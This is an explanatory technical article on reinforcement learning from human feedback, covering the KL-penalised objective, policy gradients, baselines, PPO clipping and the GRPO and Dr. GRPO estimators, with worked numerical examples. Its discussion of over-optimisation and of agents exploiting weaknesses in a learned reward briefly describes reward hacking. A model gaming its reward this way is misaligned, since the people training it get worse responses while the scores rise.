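# Policy gradients, reward models and KL penalties in reinforcement learning from human feedback

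## Language models as policies and the three parts of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second network learns from the comparisons to score any response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty discourages the model from moving far from a frozen copy of itself from before this training. The method became widely known with ChatGPT in 2022, and developers still use it, usually alongside newer kinds of training.

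The score only estimates what people would prefer, so if training against it goes on too long, the score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The method's success and this failure both follow from one objective, a formula containing a reward and a penalty. Understanding the formula requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning and a little from information theory.

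### Text as a series of actions

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each possible action in every state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a finish.

A language model fits this description with little adjustment. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every point it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The prompt $x$ is the starting state. Each token $y_t$ is an action, and the state that follows is the prompt plus everything written so far. In the formal version in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), a special end-of-sentence token closes the episode, and the finished response $y$ is the record of what happened in it. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model itself,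 with $\theta$ standing for its weights. The GPT-2 model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it has 50,257 possible actions at every step. The probability of a whole response of $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

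Text is an unusual case for reinforcement learning in two ways. First, a language model's next state is the old text with one token appended, so the only randomness comes from the policy's own sampling, whereas a robot's next position depends on physics. Second, RLHF begins with a model that already writes fluently, while an agent learning a game often begins with random moves. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that such a model puts most of the probability at each step on a few tokens, however large the vocabulary.

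### One action or many

RLHF normally gives a single reward at the end, for the whole response. This allows a simpler description in which the prompt is the state, the complete response is a single action, and the episode ends after that action. Reinforcement learning calls this a contextual bandit, after the slot machine, where one pull doesn't affect the next. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main advantage of this description is that there is no need to explore how the environment behaves, because appending a token has only one possible result.

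Many algorithms work the same way whether they treat a response as one action or each token as a separate action. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the gradient of its log-probability is the sum of the gradients of the token log-probabilities. An algorithm that credits every token with the full final reward therefore computes the same update in both cases.

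The descriptions are no longer equivalent once tokens in the same response receive different credit. This happens in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm most associated with RLHF, which usually trains an extra network to predict future reward from each partial response. It would also happen with discounting, the common practice of multiplying a reward by a factor $\gamma<1$ for each step between the action and the reward. Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that virtually every RLHF implementation sets $\gamma=1$. The reward model judges the whole response, so there is no principled reason to give its early tokens less credit.

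Researchers disagree about whether the token-by-token description is useful. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that partial responses have no true reward of their own, so modelling them is unnecessary, and in their experiments treating the full response as one action preserved performance. *DPO Meets PPO* argues that this bandit description ignores the fact that the model writes one token at a time, and that token-level rewards have advantages. The two papers consider somewhat different settings, since Ahmadian and colleagues keep the single score at the end and *DPO Meets PPO* replaces it with token-wise rewards. The bandit description loses little when there is only one score, but it fits less well when a model calls tools, runs code or browses the web during an episode, because the state then contains text that the policy did not write. Lambert expects that discounting may matter again in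 those cases.

### Expected reward

Sampling makes the reward random, so training aims at its average. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the dataset of prompts and $r(x,y)$ the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The *expected reward* of the policy is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\Big]$$

The expected reward is the average score over infinitely many repetitions of drawing a prompt, sampling a response from the policy and scoring that response. If a prompt has only two possible responses, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, a policy that generates A nine times in ten has an expected reward of 0.9 on that prompt. Training estimates the expected reward with the mean reward over a batch of sampled responses.

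The weights $\theta$ appear in this formula only in the distribution that responses are sampled from. Changing them changes how often the policy produces a given response, but not that response's score. Ordinary back-propagation cannot pass through the sampling of a token, and the policy gradient avoids this problem.

### KL divergence in both directions

The penalty needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the frozen copy. RLHF uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt,

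$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The quantity in brackets, the log-ratio, is positive for a response that the policy is more likely to write than the reference model is, and negative for one it is less likely to write. Averaging the log-ratio over the policy's own responses gives the *reverse KL*. The *forward KL*, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$, swaps the two models in the ratio and averages over the reference model's responses. Both are zero when the models assign the same probabilities to every response, and positive otherwise. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that practitioners speak loosely of a "KL distance", though it does not meet the formal definition of a distance. One reason is that the two directions can give different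 values.

Take the responses A and B again, with a reference model that writes each half the time and a policy that writes A with probability 0.9. With natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.9\log\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.368$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)=0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.511$$

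The gap between the two KLs widens as the policy's probability for B approaches zero. When the policy gives A a probability of 0.99, the reverse KL is 0.637 and the forward KL is 1.614. When that probability reaches 1, the reverse KL is only $\log 2\approx 0.693$, while the forward KL is infinite. The reverse KL therefore stays fairly small when the policy stops producing something the reference model used to write, but it can be much larger when the policy starts producing something the reference model hardly ever wrote. For example, if the reference model gives B a probability of 0.01 and the policy raises it to 0.5, the reverse KL is 1.614.

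No one can sum over every possible response to a real prompt, but the product rule for token probabilities makes the reverse KL manageable. Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio of token $t$, which is its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, given the same preceding text. These token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole response, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\ell_1+\ell_2+\cdots+\ell_T\big]$$

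Averaging each term over the possible next tokens turns it into a KL divergence between two next-token distributions. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states that the KL of a sequence is the expected sum of its token-level KLs. The expectation weights each token-level KL by the probability that the policy reaches that point in the response. Suppose responses are two tokens long, each token is A or B, and the reference model always gives A and B equal probability. The policy writes A first with probability 0.9. After an A it gives both tokens equal probability, and after a B it writes A with probability 0.9. The first token contributes 0.368. The second contributes $0.1\times 0.368$, because the policy differs from the reference there only after a B, which has probability 0.1. The total is 0.405. Computing the KL directly from the four possible responses,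 which have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.09 and 0.01 under the policy and 0.25 each under the reference model, also gives 0.405.

A training run can estimate this quantity by adding up the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative for a single response, such as BB in the example, which has a log-ratio of $\log 0.04\approx -3.2$. The run can instead compute the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of the sampled response. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) proves that this second estimate is also right on average and that its variance is never larger than the first's.

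### The pipeline and the objective

RLHF usually runs in three stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes them as follows.

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* A pretrained model learns to imitate responses that people wrote to sample prompts. Good demonstrations are costly, and for qualities such as tone or politeness no single response is the correct one.
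2. *Reward modelling.* People compare responses that models generated, which is easier than writing an ideal one. A network $r_\phi(x,y)$, often a language model whose output layer has given way to a single number, learns to score responses in agreement with those choices.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The fine-tuned model becomes the policy, and a frozen copy of it becomes the reference model. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm updates $\theta$.

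Lambert reports that the early recipe used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, and that InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, used 33,000 prompts for reward modelling and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Recipes have since grown. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, uses about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as matching a known answer. As of 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of training, and some developers train separate specialist models and merge them at the end.

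The reinforcement-learning stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with the KL term averaged over prompts as well. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. The policy gradient turns scored samples into a change in the weights. The reward model supplies the scores, which stand in for human judgement on responses that no person has read. The penalty lowers the objective as the policy moves away from the reference model, where the reward model's scores may be less reliable.

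The two-response example shows the trade. The reference model again picks evenly, and A earns a reward of 1 and B nothing.

| Policy's probability of A | Expected reward | Reverse KL | Objective, β = 0.5 | Objective, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.716 | 0.863 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.926 |

The last step from 0.90 to 0.99 adds more penalty than reward at $\beta=0.5$, but gives a net gain at $\beta=0.1$. The best policy for any given $\beta$ has an exact formula.

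Since the KL is itself an average over the policy's responses, the penalty can move inside the expectation. Maximising the objective is then the same as maximising the average of a *shaped reward*,

$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Ahmadian and colleagues call the KL penalty crucial because the model's text loses coherence without it. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL term against a reference policy is still the most popular safeguard in RLHF as of 2026. However, many recipes for training on verifiable rewards turn the term off.

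| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$, $y$ | A prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and a response to it |
| $y_t$, $y_{<t}$ | The token at position $t$, and the tokens before it |
| $\pi_\theta$ | The policy: the language model in training, with weights $\theta$ |
| $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | The reference model: a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning |
| $r_\phi(x,y)$ | The reward model's score, with weights $\phi$ |
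| $\beta$ | The coefficient of the KL penalty; a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference model |
| $R(x,y)$ | The shaped reward |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Reverse KL, which "the KL penalty" means unless stated otherwise |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$ | Forward KL |

Notation varies between papers. Ziegler and colleagues write $\rho$ for the reference model, whereas Liu and colleagues use $\rho$ for the prompt distribution and $\tau$ in place of $\beta$.

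### Where the parts came from

The policy gradient is the oldest part. Ronald Williams published the REINFORCE algorithm in 1992, and *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch* (2021) credits policy-gradient methods more generally to Sutton and colleagues in 1999. By the mid-2010s researchers were applying REINFORCE to text, with rewards that a program could compute, usually BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Both measure overlap with a human-written text. *Neural Language Generation* (2020), a survey, reports that gains in the metric during that period did not always show up when people judged the output.

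Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) introduced the penalty in *Sequence Tutor* because they distrusted their rewards. They had a network that had learned to write melodies from data, and a set of music-theory rules to serve as a reward. Earlier work had let reinforcement learning overwrite what the network had learned, so they kept a fixed copy of it and maximised reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the reverse KL from that copy. Multiplying through by $c$ gives the RLHF objective with $c$ in place of $\beta$. They also tried adding only the copy's log-probability to the reward, and noted that this omits the penalty's other term, $-\log\pi_\theta$, which rewards variety. Without that term, the best policy is deterministic and always makes the same choice in the same state. Listeners rated the melodies produced after reinforcement learning as significantly more pleasing than those of the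 original network. The training used variants of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, rather than policy gradients.

Learned rewards came from work on games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. A network learned a reward from the answers while the agent trained on that reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because they wanted an algorithm robust to a reward that kept changing as new comparisons came in. The continuing comparisons also helped stop the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned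 reward. The training objective had no penalty for moving away from a reference model.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined the KL term from Jaques with the comparisons from Christiano, and used PPO to train GPT-2 on the shaped reward.

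## The policy gradient and its variants

The policy gradient rewrites the derivative of the expected reward $J(\theta)$ as an average over sampled responses, which a training run can estimate.

### Deriving the gradient

For a single prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over every possible response, and its gradient follows in four lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) &= \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\\
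&= \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The second line moves the gradient past the reward, because the score of a given response does not depend on $\theta$. Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of his online course that the derivation cannot stop there because $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution, so we cannot sample from it. The third line uses the log-derivative identity. By the chain rule, $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, and therefore $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. Each term is now weighted by the probability of its response, so the sum is an average over the policy's own responses.

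A training run samples $N$ responses, multiplies each one's $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ by its reward, averages the results, and moves $\theta$ a small step in that direction. Back-propagation computes $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the same vector that supervised fine-tuning would follow to imitate $y$. The policy gradient therefore trains the model to imitate its own samples, weighted by reward. A negative reward makes the response less likely.

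The derivation also covers episodes in which a model calls tools. The probability of such an episode includes the probabilities of the tools' replies, but these do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. A search result therefore adds no term to the policy gradient, although it affects what the policy writes next.

### Any number can serve as the reward

The reward enters the update only as a number that multiplies a vector. No gradient passes through the reward, so it does not have to be differentiable, and it can come from a person's rating, a neural network or a program that checks an answer. This is why the same family of algorithms works for both RLHF and training on verifiable rewards.

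The policy gradient has no mechanism for detecting errors in the reward. If a reward model gives a score of 3 to a response that deserves −1, the update is the same as if 3 were correct. Protection against such errors has to come from elsewhere, such as a better reward model, a KL penalty or stopping training early.

The estimate also contains no information about responses that the policy did not sample. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that if a model never samples a correct solution, reinforcement learning has no correct solution to reinforce. They sampled eight answers per question from several pretrained models and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. All the models produced some correct answers before any reinforcement learning.

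The shaped reward needs more care than a plain score, because its penalty contains $\log\pi_\theta$ and so does depend on the weights.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the policy assigns them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A reward model gives them proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The gradient is the same whether C is an excellent answer that the policy rarely finds or a bad one that the reward model overrates.

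The policy here has one adjustable number per answer, its logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a softmax, the derivative of $\log\pi_y$ with respect to $z_i$ is $1-\pi_i$ if $y=i$ and $-\pi_i$ otherwise. Putting this into the policy gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\sum_j\pi_j r_j=0.42$$

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
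| Probability $\pi_i$ | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Proxy reward $r_i$ | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Reward minus the mean | −0.42 | 0.58 | 2.58 |
| Gradient on the logit | −0.252 | 0.226 | 0.026 |

C has by far the highest reward, but the gradient for its logit is about a ninth of B's because the gradient multiplies each answer's advantage by its probability. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the probabilities are 0.483, 0.506 and 0.011. After five steps they are about 0.16, 0.84 and 0.009. C has become slightly less likely, even though every step raised its logit, because B's logit rose faster.

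B stops gaining once the mean reward, which rises as A disappears, reaches B's reward of 1. Once A has gone, the push on C is $2\pi_C(1-\pi_C)$, with an equal push against B. This push is 0.02 when C has a probability of 0.01, 0.18 at 0.10 and 0.50 at 0.50. An answer can therefore stay rare for a long stretch of training and then take over quickly. Without a penalty, C keeps gaining until it has nearly all the probability.

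Those figures are exact averages, but a real run estimates them from samples. A batch of 100 responses contains C once on average, and 37% of such batches don't contain it. Each time C appears, it adds about 2.55 to the gradient of its own logit, before dividing by the batch size. These rare, large contributions make up most of the average gradient of 0.026.

### Baselines and advantages

Much of this noise is unrelated to which answer is better. Suppose the reward model added 10 to all three scores. The ranking and the expected gradient would stay the same, but sampling A, the worst answer, would now push A's logit up by $10\times0.4=4$. Sampling B or C would push A's logit down by more, 6.6 or 7.8, but would happen less often, so the updates would reliably lower A's logit only when averaged over many samples.

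The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, a typical reward for the prompt, and use $r-b$ as the weight. The difference is the *advantage*. Subtracting $b$ changes the expected gradient by $-b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and that average is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

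Probabilities sum to 1, so raising some must lower others by the same total. The proof requires $b$ to be independent of the sampled response, but $b$ may depend on the prompt and, in the token-by-token description, on the text before the current token.

In the three-answer example, the variance of a single-sample estimate, summed over the three logits, is 0.305 without a baseline. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.42 reduces it to 0.113. Adding 10 to every score raises the variance without a baseline to 55.7, and subtracting the new mean of 10.42 brings it back to 0.113. The best constant baseline for the original scores is 0.68, which gives a variance of 0.081. It differs from the mean because it gives more weight to responses with large gradients. The mean is much easier to estimate, though, and most of the gain comes from removing the offset.

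### REINFORCE and leave-one-out baselines

REINFORCE applies this formula directly. It samples a response, subtracts a baseline from its reward, and multiplies the result by the gradient of the response's log-probability. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that such updates lie along the gradient of expected reward. The name stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor X Offset Reinforcement X Characteristic Eligibility", where the three factors are, in modern terms, the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$.

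A simple baseline is the average of all rewards so far in training. It ignores the difficulty of the prompt, so every response to an easy prompt looks good and every response to a hard one looks bad. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) estimates a separate baseline for each prompt. It samples $k$ responses and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j$$

Lambert works through an example with four responses, whose rewards are 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. The baseline for the first response is the mean reward of the other three, 0.467, so its advantage is +0.333. The advantages of the others are, in order, −0.333, +0.067 and −0.067. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage.

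Leaving a response's own reward out of its baseline keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the proof requires. Including it would do little harm, because the advantage would only be multiplied by $(k-1)/k$, which is three quarters for four responses, and adjusting the learning rate can offset a constant factor. RLOO requires extra sampling but, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes, it needs no second network in memory to estimate the baseline.

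### Learned value functions

PPO usually has a *value function* $V(s_t)$, or critic, which uses the prompt and the text written so far to predict the reward still to come. In RLHF the critic is another language model, often initialised from the reward model or the fine-tuned model, and it learns by minimising the squared error of its predictions. Because it makes a prediction at every position, PPO can estimate a separate advantage for each token.

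The simplest way to use it is to subtract the prediction from the final reward. Another is to measure how much the prediction changed when the policy added a token. With no discounting, this one-step estimate is

$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) introduced, blends the two with a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

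$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

If a three-token response receives a final reward of 1 and the critic predicts 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 before the three tokens, the one-step advantage estimates are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4.

| $\lambda$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

At $\lambda=0$ the second token gets a negative advantage because the critic's prediction fell after it, even though the response turned out well. With an accurate critic, this assigns credit more precisely than a single score for the whole response can, but errors in the critic bias the update, and more samples will not correct that. At $\lambda=1$ the critic serves only as a baseline, so an inaccurate critic leaves noise in the estimate but does not bias it. Lambert gives $\lambda=0.95$ as a common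 default for language models.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Matching*, cite this bias as a reason not to use a critic. They treat the whole response as one action and use a leave-one-out estimate, then train the policy's log-ratio to the reference model to match the advantage. On fresh samples, their loss has the same gradient as the KL-penalised objective, but with the opposite sign because they minimise the loss.

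### PPO's ratio and clipping

The policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses, so strictly a batch is good for one update. Sampling is expensive, and PPO takes several steps on the same batch. It corrects for the difference with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the batch. It changes with every batch, unlike the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which stays fixed throughout training. Since $\nabla\rho_t=\rho_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and the ratio is 1 before the first step, the gradient of $\rho_tA_t$ at that point is exactly the policy gradient. Later steps can push the ratio far from 1, where the correction becomes unreliable. PPO therefore maximises

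$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

averaged over tokens, with $\varepsilon$ usually between 0.1 and 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint.

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. The table gives the objective at three new probabilities, for advantages of +2 and −2.

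| New probability | Ratio | Objective, A = +2 | Effect on the token | Objective, A = −2 | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Pushed up | −1.6 | None |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.2 | Pushed up | −2.2 | Pushed down |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 2.4 | None | −2.6 | Pushed down |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the gradient can bring it back. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes the resulting objective as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped one.

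Clipping limits the objective's incentive to move the policy outside the range, but it doesn't bound the ratio or the KL divergence itself (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). A single large step can overshoot the range, and because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens can push a clipped token's ratio further out.

The range is also relative, so a rare response's gradient disappears after a small increase in probability. If C in the three-answer example has a probability of 0.01, its gradient disappears above 0.012. Growing by at most 20% per batch, C would need at least 22 batches to reach 0.5. DAPO, a 2025 variant of PPO-style training for reasoning models, raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8, which would reduce the minimum to 16 batches.

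### Why simpler estimators suit language models

PPO was designed for problems such as controlling simulated robots that begin with random behaviour, where one bad update can ruin a policy. Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether its safeguards help when the policy is already a fluent language model. When they trained Llama-7B on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward increased with $\lambda$ and was highest at $\lambda = 1$. Across their experiments, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it either made no difference or slightly improved performance.

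They also compared whole algorithms. GPT-4 judged each trained model's output against reference responses from the dataset, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
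| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

PPO's deficit on Llama may be exaggerated by a bad training run, since the PPO-trained model averaged 16.5 tokens per response, against 60.6 for RLOO with four samples. The gap on summaries is smaller and more credible. The study used no human raters and did not examine over-optimisation, so it shows that RLOO optimises a reward well, but not that longer optimisation is any safer with RLOO.

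Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the variance of the gradient is already low, because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Accepting bias to reduce variance further is therefore not worthwhile. RLOO also has the practical advantage of using less memory. PPO keeps four models loaded: the policy, critic, reference model and reward model. RLOO removes the critic, which is often as large as the policy.

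### GRPO and its two biases

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the critic but keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning, and DeepSeek used it again for the model in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and computes

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

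Every token in response $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$. The original objective averages the clipped terms over the tokens of each response, then over the group. It applies the KL penalty in the loss instead of in the reward.

Liu and colleagues identified two biases in this formula. One comes from averaging over tokens, which divides each response's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones.

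DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias from dividing by response length may account for part of the growth. They also found this division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although it isn't in PPO's formula. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

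The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. The next table gives the advantages under RLOO, GRPO and GRPO without this division, for a group of eight answers with rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In each cell, the first number is for a correct answer and the second for a wrong one.

| Correct answers | RLOO | Mean subtracted only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
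| 1 of 8 | +1.00, −0.14 | +0.88, −0.13 | +2.65, −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.57, −0.57 | +0.50, −0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.14, −1.00 | +0.13, −0.88 | +0.38, −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation triples the advantages in a group where right and wrong responses split seven to one, but only doubles them in an evenly split group. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that prompts whose responses nearly all get the same reward have the largest advantages. That holds for the one response that differs from the rest, but the average size of an advantage is still lower in the seven-to-one group (0.66 against 1.00). The division only narrows the even group's relative lead. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that for right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update. When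 it is zero, the group produces no update, and DAPO discards it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. In a large group the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so GRPO follows $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ instead of $\nabla p$. The first expression is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which rises most steeply when $p$ is close to 0 or 1.

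*Dr. GRPO* (for "GRPO done right"), a correction by Liu and colleagues, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and divides the loss by a constant instead of the response's length. Its advantage therefore equals RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. Liu and colleagues also drop the KL term, arguing that a rule-based checker does not become less accurate as the policy moves away from the reference model.

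When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, response length rose with reward under both, so the bias cannot explain all of the growth. But under GRPO, responses kept lengthening after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO avoided this and produced much shorter wrong answers on five test sets, with no loss of accuracy.

The case against dividing by length is stronger than the case against dividing by the standard deviation. A prompt that the policy solves once in eight attempts may be the most useful one in the batch, and Lambert points out that it gets less weight without the standard deviation division. GRPO gives the single correct answer a weight of 2.65, while Dr. GRPO gives it 0.88. Whether the extra weight helps depends on whether the rare success reflects good reasoning or a lucky guess. With a learned reward model, it could also reflect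 a scoring error.

### Recent practice

GRPO and its relatives have become the usual choice for training on verifiable rewards. According to Lambert, the choice of algorithm in ordinary RLHF matters less than the data and reward, and mostly affects stability, efficiency and engineering effort. Many runs take only one gradient step per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1, so clipping never takes effect and PPO's update becomes an ordinary policy gradient. Others take more. DAPO takes 16 steps per batch, while Tülu 3 made four passes over each batch for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one for its 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

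Two newer variants, both from developers of large mixture-of-experts models, change how the ratio is computed or applied. These models activate only part of the network for each token, and their token-level ratios can be erratic. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. CISPO, from the company MiniMax, limits the ratio's size but treats it as a fixed weight on $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so every token still contributes a gradient. Under PPO's rule, a rare token that begins an important reasoning step can lose its gradient after a small increase in its probability.

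Much of the current work deals with samples that come from a distribution $q$ slightly different from $\pi_\theta$, although the derivation assumes the two are the same. Large training runs generate text with one piece of software and compute gradients with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Often they also use different weights, because generation continues while training updates the model. A common remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio $\pi_\theta/q$ and caps that ratio, at 2 in one widely used codebase.

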